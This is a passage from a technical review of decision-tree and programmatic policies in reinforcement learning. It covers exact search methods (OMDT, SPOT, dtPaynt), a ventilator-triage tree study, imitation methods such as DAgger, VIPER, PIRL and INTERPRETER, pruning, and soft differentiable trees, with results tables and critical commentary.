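In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the best tree OMDT found in two hours scored 0.61 at depth 2 but only 0.43 at depth 3. The best tree of depth 3 must score at least 0.61, because any tree of depth 2 can be turned into one of depth 3 by adding tests that make no difference. OMDT scored lower at depth 3 because its search was unfinished, not because small trees can't do better. VIPER, an imitation method, found a tree of depth 3 that scored 0.80.

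The search is slow because the optimisation problem grows with the number of states, and the running time can grow exponentially with the problem's size. The tic-tac-toe version has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, whereas the smallest frozen lake has 328 variables and took two seconds. Even with unlimited computing power, a tree with eight leaves could not use all nine possible moves in tic-tac-toe, because each leaf selects only one move.

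### Splitting the problem into rounds

*SPOT*, published in October 2025, tackles the running time by separating the dynamics from the tree. Its algorithm, also called SPOT, starts with some policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then treats those values as fixed and looks for the tree $T$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s}w_s\,q_{\text{old}}(s,T(s))$$

Here $T(s)$ is the tree's action in state $s$, and $q_{\text{old}}$ is the expected return from taking that action once and following the old policy afterwards. The weight $w_s$ sets how much each state counts. After finding the tree, SPOT calculates the new values and begins another round.

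Fixing the values turns each round into something like fitting a classification tree, because one state's action no longer affects the values used for other states. The search branches only on the parts of the tree, whereas OMDT also branches on variables for each state. SPOT computes an upper bound by assigning each state to the best leaf it could still reach and adding up the results. Several processors can share this work. On a 4,093-state problem based on the FireWire cable standard, a general solver took 11,528 seconds to complete one round, while SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten cores.

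SPOT lacks OMDT's guarantee because each round finds the best tree for the old values, which may be a bad tree once the values change. Suppose the factory's current policy always repairs the machine, for a return of 3, and each state is weighted by the number of times the current policy visits it. The machine never reaches Worn, so only Start has any weight. Running the machine there seems to be worth 4, because the old policy would repair it afterwards. The new tree therefore runs the machine in Start, but it must also run it in Worn, and the true return falls to −1.

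SPOT limits the damage by keeping the best tree from all its rounds. The paper proves that the method reaches the optimal policy only if the permitted trees can express that policy and every weight is positive. Size-limited trees often fail the first condition. The paper's experiments set all the weights to 1, which avoids the mistake in the factory but gives very rare states as much influence as common ones.

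The comparison with OMDT covers nine problems, with trees of depth 3 and an hour for each method. A second version of SPOT had a warm start, which means that it began from the tree that OMDT had found after five minutes. The scores are normalised returns:

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
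| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| CSMA 2-4 | 7,958 | −0.0116 | −0.0117 | 0.0001 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| WLAN 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| WLAN 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

SPOT with a warm start scored lower than OMDT on three of the nine problems, by a wide margin on the tiger problem, although the paper claims that it "consistently outperforms" OMDT. Without the warm start, SPOT scored lower on four. The table gives a single figure for each method, so readers can't tell whether differences of a few thousandths would recur in a second run.

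The largest percentage gains are so high mainly because the starting scores were close to zero. The paper reports a 506% improvement on CSMA 2-2, a model of devices sharing a network, but the score only rose from 0.0005 to 0.0029. The 1,202% gain on FireWire also started from a low score, though the rise from 0.049 to 0.638 is a real improvement.

On tic-tac-toe, OMDT scores −1.01 after an hour, while Vos and Verwer reported −0.06 after five minutes and 0.43 after two hours. The two papers probably used different scales or different versions of the game, which would mean their scores aren't directly comparable. SPOT looks better at depth 4, where it beat OMDT on seven of the nine problems without a warm start. On FireWire it scored 0.637, while OMDT stayed slightly below zero. SPOT's advantage is therefore clearest on larger searches, as expected from its design.

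### Ruling out whole families of trees

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a different method in their program dtPaynt. It starts with the family of all trees of a given depth and finds the actions that at least one of them could take in each state. It then solves the MDP with only those actions, without requiring that a single tree produce the resulting policy. The return of that policy is an upper bound on the return of every tree in the family. If the bound is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the family.

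If the limit is higher, dtPaynt uses a logic solver to check whether any tree in the family matches the policy just calculated. If one does, that tree becomes the new best, and the family needs no further search. Otherwise, the solver identifies a few states, often only two, for which no single tree in the family can produce all the policy's actions. The solver then looks for two trees that differ in a single choice and together produce those actions, and dtPaynt splits the family on that choice.

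In the factory, the calculated policy would run the machine in Start and repair it in Worn. A tree that can test only for recent repairs cannot do both. Two trees that differ in one leaf action together make both choices, so dtPaynt would split the family into trees that run the machine in that leaf and trees that repair it. Solving the two halves gives −1 and 3.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with OMDT on 21 models at eight depths, allowing 20 minutes for each run. On the ten smaller models, they performed about equally well, with OMDT slightly ahead on two. On the 11 larger ones, OMDT never did better than dtPaynt at any depth. On three of these, dtPaynt found trees within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT barely improved on a policy with no tests. The time limit was a sixth of the one in Vos and Verwer's experiments, so OMDT may have missed some improvements it would have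 found later. Most of dtPaynt's runs also reached the time limit, so its trees usually weren't proven to be the best of their depth.

Unlike exact copying, dtPaynt can trade a little return for a much smaller tree. On a model of computers that must reach agreement, it found a tree with ten tests that scored above 0.93, while an exact copy of the optimal policy was about 38 times larger. The method does less well when a good policy needs a tree with more than eight levels. On one maze, its tree was 25 times smaller than the exact copy but scored only 0.76.

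dtPaynt can also shorten an existing tree by replacing one branch at a time and leaving the rest alone. Starting from an exact copy with 236 tests for a network model with 1.5 million states, it produced a tree with 22 tests and a score of 0.99. The same procedure cut a tree for a larger version of the agreement problem from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many to read.

Some of the smallest trees depend on a convention. When a leaf names an action that isn't available in the current state, the policy chooses at random among the actions that are. On a model with about a million states, this allowed dtPaynt to reach the optimal return with a tree that had no tests and named a single action. Engineers might accept such a policy for a network protocol, but a hospital could hardly give it to staff as a treatment rule.

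### Ventilator triage

Grand-Clément and colleagues applied tree policies to a decision with much higher stakes, namely who gets a ventilator when there aren't enough. They used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at three hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. The hospitals used up to 253 ventilators at once but never ran out, and 543 of the patients died. The researchers asked how many more would have died under different rules if there had been fewer ventilators.

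In their MDP, the state is the patient's SOFA score, which measures how many organs are failing and how badly, together with whether it has risen or fallen. Decisions fall at the same three points as in New York's guidelines. A death costs 100 and a survival 1, with adjustments that discourage long use of a ventilator. Their algorithm does not guarantee the best tree, but the one it found is short:

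```
When the patient first needs a ventilator: IF SOFA is 11 or more, do not ventilate
After 48 and 120 hours: IF SOFA is 10 or more, withdraw the ventilator
```

The rules apply only when every ventilator is in use. To test them, the researchers built a separate simulation that drew patients at random from the records and followed them hour by hour as they competed for machines. With 180 ventilators, the average number of deaths was:

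| Rule | Deaths | Above the 543 with no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy using SOFA | 568.5 | 25.5 |

Compared with first come, first served, the unrestricted policy prevented 17 deaths in the simulation and the tree prevented about 11. Choosing the readable tree therefore led to between five and six more deaths, a kind of loss that most of the benchmark studies do not have to report.

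New York's guidelines are as readable as the tree, but they saved only two or three more people than no triage. Ideally, such rules turn away patients who would die even on a ventilator. At the start, the guidelines did this worse than a lottery would have, because more than 40% of the patients they turned away would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients.

Adding information to the tree did not improve on using SOFA alone. Adding age led to more deaths and raised the average number of patients turned away from 192 to 234. Adding patients' other illnesses made little difference. More features mean more states and fewer patients in each, so the estimated probabilities become less reliable. The result may reflect the small dataset rather than the medical value of the added information.

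### Optimal stopping

Stopping problems often represent the dynamics with simulated histories instead of a table of probabilities. Ciocan and Mišić grow their tree from the top, as CART does, but they judge each test by the average reward the resulting tree would earn over complete histories. Suppose three simulated transplant patients each receive two offers, with organ qualities of 4 then 9, 7 then 3, and 5 then 6. The reward is the quality of the accepted organ, or 0 if the patient accepts neither.

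A policy that accepts everything earns an average of 5.3. Accepting only organs of quality 5 or more raises the average to 7, and a cut-off of 6 raises it to 7.3, because the third patient now waits for the better organ. A cut-off of 8 lowers it to 3, since two patients end up with nothing. The algorithm would keep the cut-off of 6 and then look for another test that improves the average. Because this search is greedy, it may miss the best tree.

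Ciocan and Mišić mainly applied their trees to financial options, whose holder must decide when to exercise them. They reported that the trees earned more than established methods whose policies are hard to read. Option pricing suits the approach because analysts can simulate as many complete price histories as they like from a standard model. Unlike most transplant records, those histories continue after the decision to stop.

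### What known dynamics require in practice

OMDT and SPOT need a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. For the shop with 101 stock levels and 100 possible actions, that is about a million numbers. The shop's owner can calculate them all from an average of 15 customers a day and a standard formula for random arrivals, instead of estimating each one. The rules of a game or the specification of a network protocol also determine all the probabilities, which explains why such problems dominate the tests.

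Starting from records is harder. The Bronx hospitals never took a patient off a ventilator early to free it for someone else, so Grand-Clément and colleagues had no data on what happens to such patients and had to assume a probability of death. Their main results use 0.99, although the doctors who worked with them thought 0.90 or 0.95 more realistic. They repeated the simulation with other probabilities and report a consistent pattern. They also varied the costs in the MDP.

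Such checks cover only the assumptions that the researchers varied. The simulation drew on the same 807 patients who had supplied the transition probabilities, so it did not test the tree on new patients. Its confidence intervals, less than two deaths wide, describe random variation between simulated runs, not error in the model. OMDT's proof that a tree is optimal likewise holds only for the probabilities it was given.

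The paper also warns that its results do not carry over to other diseases. A hospital facing a new virus would need new records before it could calculate a rule, and it would have the fewest at the start of the outbreak, when it might need the rule most.

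## Copying a neural network's policy into a tree or program

Many problems have a simulator but no table of transition probabilities. A driving game can show where a car ends up after a given turn of the wheel, but nobody has listed the chance of every possible next position. OMDT can't run without such a table, as Vos and Verwer acknowledge, whereas reinforcement learning can train a neural network from the simulator alone. Imitation learning then uses the network as a teacher for a readable student. The usual procedure is:

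1. Train a neural network in the simulator until it performs well. This is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher and record each state it meets and the action it takes.
3. Fit a tree, the student, to these pairs as if the actions were correct labels.
4. Run the student and record the states it meets.
5. Look up the action the teacher would take in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the data.
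6. Fit a new student to all the data, then repeat from step 4.
7. Keep the student that does best in fresh runs.

The teacher can label any state, so ordinary classification-tree software can fit the tree. Stopping after step 3 often produces a student that performs far worse than its accuracy on the teacher's data suggests.

### Why plain copying lets errors build up

Suppose a teacher always drives in the left lane of a two-lane road and would return there at once from the right lane. Its records contain only the left lane, so a student can match them by learning to stay in whichever lane it is in. At each step, the student changes lane by mistake with probability ε. After one such slip, it stays in the wrong lane until another slip takes it back. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of steps in the wrong lane is

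$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote this formula from an example Kääriäinen published in 2006. When ε is 0.01, the student spends about 0.5 steps in the wrong lane in a 10-step run and 28.7 in a 100-step run. The second run is ten times as long but has more than 50 times as many steps in the wrong lane. If each slip affected only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

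A general bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $C$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's error rate on the states the teacher visits. Then

$$C(\text{student})\ \le\ C(\text{teacher})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

At each of the $T$ steps, the student has a chance of about ε of leaving the teacher's path. It then has no training data showing what to do next, so each departure may add a cost of up to 1 at every remaining step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is no lower than the maximum possible. The extra cost is smaller in many problems, but Ross and colleagues note that in some it grows with the square of $T$.

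### How DAgger changes the bound

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies produced. This is impractical when a task has thousands of steps. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which consists of steps 2 to 7 above and produces a single policy.

On the two-lane road, the first student's slips take it into the right lane, where the teacher's label is "move left". The next student can learn this from the new data. If it still makes the wrong choice 1% of the time in either lane, it spends an average of one step in 100 in the wrong lane, down from 28.7. For DAgger, the bound becomes

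$$C(\text{student})\ \le\ C(\text{teacher})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any permitted student could achieve on the states collected over all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. On the road, $u$ is 1, because the teacher would return to the left lane at the next step.

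The improvement depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong action lets a balancing pole fall, all later rewards are lost, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The bound also helps only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small. A tree with eight leaves may be too small to match a complicated teacher on the collected states, regardless of how many rounds of labelling are added.

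An easier way to collect examples of recovery is to add noise to the teacher's runs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this on a pendulum task, so the recorded runs include recoveries from positions the teacher would normally avoid. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't target the positions that the student's own mistakes lead to.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

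Basic DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) construct a problem in which this equal weighting selects the wrong student. In one version, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. Eight steps to the left, a door leads down to a prize worth 30, and the corridor beyond it is a dead end. At the right-hand end is a prize worth 29.5.

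The teacher walks left and goes through the door. Suppose the student can only go left everywhere or right everywhere. If it goes left, it agrees with the teacher at every square on the way to the door, but it misses the door and earns nothing. If it goes right, it earns 29.5 despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the teacher's estimates of return to give each state a weight:

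$$w(s)=v(s)-\min_{a}q(s,a)$$

Here $v$ and $q$ are the state and action values used earlier, calculated for the teacher's policy. The weight is therefore the value lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights and fits a tree to them with CART. In the run-or-repair example, the weights are 1 for Start and 5 for Worn, so a tree that can't separate the two states would first learn to repair in both, the better of its options.

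The weight can overstate how much a state matters, because the student may not choose the worst action. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no door ends the run with nothing, so every square on the way to the door gets the same weight as the door itself, and the weighting would not help. The proof in the paper instead uses the return the student loses through the action it actually takes. When a teacher provides no estimates of return, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action. This measures the teacher's confidence, which may not match how much the choice of action affects the return.

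Bastani and colleagues reported these results in 2018:

| Problem | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. The node counts include leaves, so the cart-pole tree has one test and the Atari Pong tree has 384. The Pong tree used a few measurements of the ball and paddle as input rather than the screen. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong. It needed 3,459 nodes for a score of 20, while VIPER needed 127.

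Those sizes suited the work's goal of letting software prove properties of the policies. A program can check 384 tests in seconds, but no person could keep them in mind.

A later comparison did not reproduce the saving over DAgger. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the two methods on the original Atari game, whereas Bastani and colleagues had used their own implementation. With the same number of nodes, the two methods' trees performed about equally well on average. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their teacher's estimates of return may have been poor. Their trees also used a different kind of test at each node and limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The weighting may still help when the estimates are good, but it can't be relied on to shrink a tree tenfold.

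### PIRL: searching for a program

A tree whose leaves each prescribe one fixed action is better suited to discrete actions, such as pressing one of three buttons in a game, than to continuous ones, such as turning a steering wheel. On the pendulum task, the depth-7 tree from the 2026 study keeps the pole upright, but it switches rapidly between fixed forces, which could wear out a real machine. A program can instead calculate a different action for every state.

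In Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the builder supplies a small programming language and a sketch, which is a template with blanks. The method, PIRL, was tested mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its sketch there allows a program to switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller sets its output from the gap between a target and a sensor reading, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. In words, one program that PIRL found for the accelerator is:

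```
IF the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, target = 0.44
ELSE target = 0.40
Acceleration = 3.97 × (target − latest engine speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps between target and engine speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)
```

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. An engineer can see that it aims for a slightly lower engine speed when the car is off the centre line, but would need a calculator to work out the acceleration.

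Searching directly for the program with the highest reward is hard because small changes to a program can change the reward erratically. PIRL therefore searches for a program whose outputs are close to a neural teacher's. It starts from the best of several rough imitations. In each round, it lists programs with a similar structure, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one closest to the teacher on a stored set of sensor histories. The new program then drives a lap, and PIRL adds the lap's sensor histories to the set, labeled with the teacher's actions. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

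Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the lap times in minutes and seconds on two tracks:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| PIRL program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| PIRL without if-then branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| PIRL without a teacher | 2:07.09 | no lap completed |
| PIRL without histories from its own laps | no lap completed | no lap completed |
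| PIRL without a sketch | no lap completed | no lap completed |

"No lap completed" means that 12 hours of searching did not produce a program that could finish a lap. The fifth row shows compounding error, since a program trained only on the teacher's laps had no guidance once it drifted from the teacher's line. The full program was 13% slower than the teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. On the easier track, the if-then branches saved only 0.04 seconds, so almost all of the performance came from the controller formula that engineers supplied.

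The programs finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while their neural-network teachers crashed on all four. The programs also steered more smoothly. A follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trained tree students as well, and the trees' results on new tracks fell between those of the networks and the programs.

These results don't establish that readable programs generalise better because of their form. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) revisits the TORCS experiments and proposes a simpler explanation, that the programs survived sharper turns because they drove more slowly. It tests this by changing the reward so that a neural network also learns to drive slowly. The 2018 comparison could not separate the two explanations because every program in it was both simpler and slower than its teacher.

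### INTERPRETER: short trees as editable code

Kohler and colleagues designed INTERPRETER to produce trees that people can read and edit. It follows the DAgger procedure and uses VIPER's weights when the teacher provides them, but it limits the number of leaves and outputs the tree as a Python program of nested if-else statements.

INTERPRETER's tests can also compare the difference between two features with a threshold, which automates the trick used for the skier and the gate. The number of differences grows quickly with the number of features. The Atari game Seaquest has 172 features, which would give 14,706 differences, so INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, leaving 54 features and 1,431 differences.

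INTERPRETER's programs, with at most 64 nodes, matched or beat their neural network teachers on six of eight Atari games and took only minutes to extract. Trees that tested one feature at a time performed far worse than the teachers on these games, even with many nodes. The programs received the positions of objects from the game's memory, so the tests did not require them to locate objects from screen images. On simulated robots, the programs matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, where the robot has to avoid falling over.

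The clearest benefit was that people could correct the programs. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for collecting them, so neither the network nor its copy learned to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board, and the share of runs that saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, but many policies trained this way fail if the opponent stops moving. Replacing one variable name fixed the fault without retraining.

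The difference between two features sometimes has an obvious meaning, as with the horizontal distance between a skier and a gate, but not always. In another test, INTERPRETER copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program reproduced all the expert's actions, but used five tests such as "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5". Subtracting days from nitrogen has no agronomic meaning, and the expert's rule is shorter, so the program is harder to read than the rule it copied.

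### When the student is much simpler than the teacher

All these methods assume that imitating a good policy is a reliable way to get a good small one. Vos and Verwer tested this by giving VIPER an ideal teacher, the unrestricted optimal policy with its exact values. They then compared VIPER's trees with those of OMDT, which maximises the return of the tree directly. Both methods had two hours and a maximum depth of 3. On the same scale as before, where 0 is random play and 1 is the unrestricted optimum, some of the average scores were:

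| Problem | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inventory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| System administrator 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT scored higher on eight of the 13 problems, VIPER scored higher on two, and they tied on three. Where they tied, a small tree could achieve the optimal return, and VIPER found such a tree.

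Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs of each policy on the largest frozen lake to see what went wrong. The optimal policy often crosses the right-hand side of the lake, so the training data contain many states from there. VIPER's tree used leaves to copy the teacher's moves in that area, but it was too small to reproduce the whole route, and its own runs never reached the right-hand side. It had too few leaves remaining for the left-hand side, where its player kept falling into holes. OMDT's tree used its leaves on the part of the lake it crossed.

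DAgger's extra rounds don't remove this problem. They add the states that the student visits, but the data still include the teacher's original runs and those of every earlier student. The labels are also chosen as if the teacher will make the next moves, a weakness that Grand-Clément and colleagues pointed out. Ross and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because $\varepsilon_N$ stays large when no permitted student can match the teacher. *SPOT* calls the difference between the best readable policy and the black-box optimum an "imitation gap", and warns that trying to reach the optimum through imitation can be counterproductive.

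The failure on XOR has a different cause, probably CART's greedy search. XOR is a series of one-shot decisions, so the student and the teacher face the same states, and OMDT's score of 1.00 shows that a tree of depth 3 is large enough. But the correct answer depends on two features together, and neither helps by itself, so CART has no good first test to pick. An exact method for fitting classification trees might have closed this gap while still imitating the teacher.

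On tic-tac-toe, VIPER found its tree by imitation in 21 seconds, while OMDT's direct search had not finished after two hours. A reasonable approach is to use direct search when the dynamics are known and the problem is small enough, and otherwise to use imitation and judge each student by its return in the simulator rather than by its agreement with the teacher.

### Starting with a large tree and pruning it

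Another approach is to let the student grow large enough to copy the teacher and shorten it afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript still under revision, used INTERPRETER's copying method with up to 1,024 leaves. Average returns for six of their ten teachers and the resulting trees were:

| Task | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
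| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree kept 56% of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the shortfall. That is plausible, since these robots need finely graded forces at several joints and each leaf supplies one fixed combination. But it conflicts with Kohler and colleagues' report that far smaller programs matched their teacher on HalfCheetah, so differences in the teachers or in how the two teams collected data may also matter. The tree beat its teacher in LunarLander, perhaps because the simpler policy left out quirks the network had learned.

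Their pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the shorter tree and accepts the change if the return stays above a set minimum. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each part separately. The check is necessary because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash. For LunarLanderContinuous, the method produced these trees among others:

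| Leaves | Average return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

A tree with 32 leaves did better than one with 126, so a builder who stopped pruning at the first sharp fall in returns would have missed it. However, returns varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160 points, so some of the rises and falls may be chance. The 32-leaf tree may also look good partly because it had the best of many noisy results. It would need testing in new runs before anyone relied on it.

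CartPole needed far less. Pruning removed nearly all of its tree without loss, leaving six leaves. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as their measure of interpretability and did not test the trees with people. They point out that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features.

### Replacing the network or describing it

Like the three rules fitted to a hospital's network, a copied tree counts as inherently interpretable only if it replaces the network. It must also be small enough for a person to follow. Once the tree makes the decisions, it should be judged by its return rather than its agreement with the network. If the network still makes them, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to every state in which the tree and the network disagree.

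In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that reconnects parts of a power grid. Their tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, and it chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. It would therefore be wrong about more than one decision in five if used to describe the network. It might still control the grid well in the network's place, since the network's top-ranked action was among the tree's top three choices 99.9% of the time and several actions may work equally well. Only running the tree on the grid simulator can show whether it does.

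A closer copy usually requires a larger tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees have about 1,800 leaves per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Kohler and colleagues point out that VIPER's larger trees are not simulatable either. Trees this large aren't inherently interpretable even when they replace the network, though software may still be able to check them.

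The effect of a correction also depends on whether the program or the network is playing the game. Changing one variable in the Pong program fixed the policy because the program was playing. If the network had still been playing, the program would have revealed a possible fault, and someone would have had to confirm that fault in the network and retrain the network.

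## Training a tree policy by trial and error

When a small tree copies a neural network, it can waste leaves on states that only the network reaches. Training the tree on its own rewards avoids this and, like copying, needs only a simulator. But the usual methods for training neural networks don't work on the tree's yes-or-no tests.

### Why hard tests block the gradient

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, run the current policy in the simulator and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. They then change the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

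$$\Delta\theta=\eta\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, and η scales the change to θ. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how small changes to θ would affect the probability of that action. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a tree gives insulin when glucose is above 10. For a patient with a reading of 9, moving the threshold to 9.99 or 10.01 doesn't change the decision, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate that a threshold of 8.5 might work better. The choice of feature has the same problem, because a test on glucose can't be turned into a test on exercise in small steps.

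### Soft trees and what hardening changes

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, made the tests gradual. Each test has the same general form as those in POETREE:

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\varphi)}}$$

The features $x$ have weights β, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold. The tree outputs μ times the "yes" branch's output plus (1 − μ) times the "no" branch's output. Every parameter now has a small effect on the action, so PPO can train the whole tree.

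After training, Silva and colleagues harden the tree so that people can read it. In each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and make the answer strictly yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

A hypothetical test for whether to inject insulin has weights of 1 on glucose and 0.9 on the change in glucose over the past hour, a threshold of 10 and an α of 1. Hardening turns it into "is glucose above 10?"

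| Patient | Weighted total | Soft test | Hardened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 9, rising by 3 | 11.7 | inject with probability 85% | do not inject |
| Glucose 11, falling by 3 | 8.3 | inject with probability 15% | inject |

Hardening reverses which action is more likely for both patients, and the second patient's glucose could fall dangerously low. The result also depends on the units. If the builder had recorded the change per half-hour, its weight would be 1.8, and hardening would discard the glucose variable instead.

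Silva and colleagues reported these average rewards for the best model of each kind:

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Tree copied from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Hardening the tree barely reduced performance on cart-pole but ruined the LunarLander policy. In the wildfire task, two drones try to stay close to two spreading fires. The hardened tree never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread north-west. A reader can see from the tree that the drones would not follow a fire that spread south-east.

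Vos and Verwer also ran these trees when they tested OMDT in 2023, but left them out of the comparison because the trees did no better than a random policy. They gave no figures, and most of their tasks were grid worlds and games that Silva and colleagues had not used.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the original tasks in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their soft trees averaged 500 on cart-pole and −124 on LunarLander, and hardening reduced these scores to 128 and −221. Both groups tried a range of settings, so the original study's near-perfect hardened tree on cart-pole may depend on details of its set-up.

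The training algorithm also affects which threshold a tree learns. Silva and colleagues studied a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, had five thresholds at which its updates stopped, only one of which was the best. The policy gradient had just one, at about 2.47. Based on this one small example, they recommended policy gradients for soft trees.

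### Adding a test only when it pays

A tree that has hard tests from the start needs no hardening. The algorithm that Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) present in *Conservative Q-Improvement* begins with a single leaf, which takes the same action everywhere, and adds tests one at a time. Each leaf stores the estimated return of every action. It also keeps estimates for a set of candidate tests, as if each test were already in place. The gain from a candidate is roughly

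$$\Delta=f\,(v_L g_L+v_R g_R)$$

Here $f$ is how often the agent reaches the leaf, and $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the shares of those visits that would go left and right. The terms $g_L$ and $g_R$ are the improvements from taking the best action on each side. Suppose the agent spends 40% of its time in a leaf and a candidate test would split those visits evenly. If a new action would earn 2 more on one side and nothing extra on the other, the gain is 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.4.

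The algorithm adds the test only if the gain exceeds a threshold. This threshold starts high, shrinks by 0.01% at each step without a new test, and returns to its starting value after each addition. From a starting value of 10, it takes about 32,000 steps to fall to 0.4, so the algorithm can add a test with a small gain only after many steps without an addition.

Roth and colleagues tested the algorithm on one task, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The averages over ten runs were:

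| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.7 |
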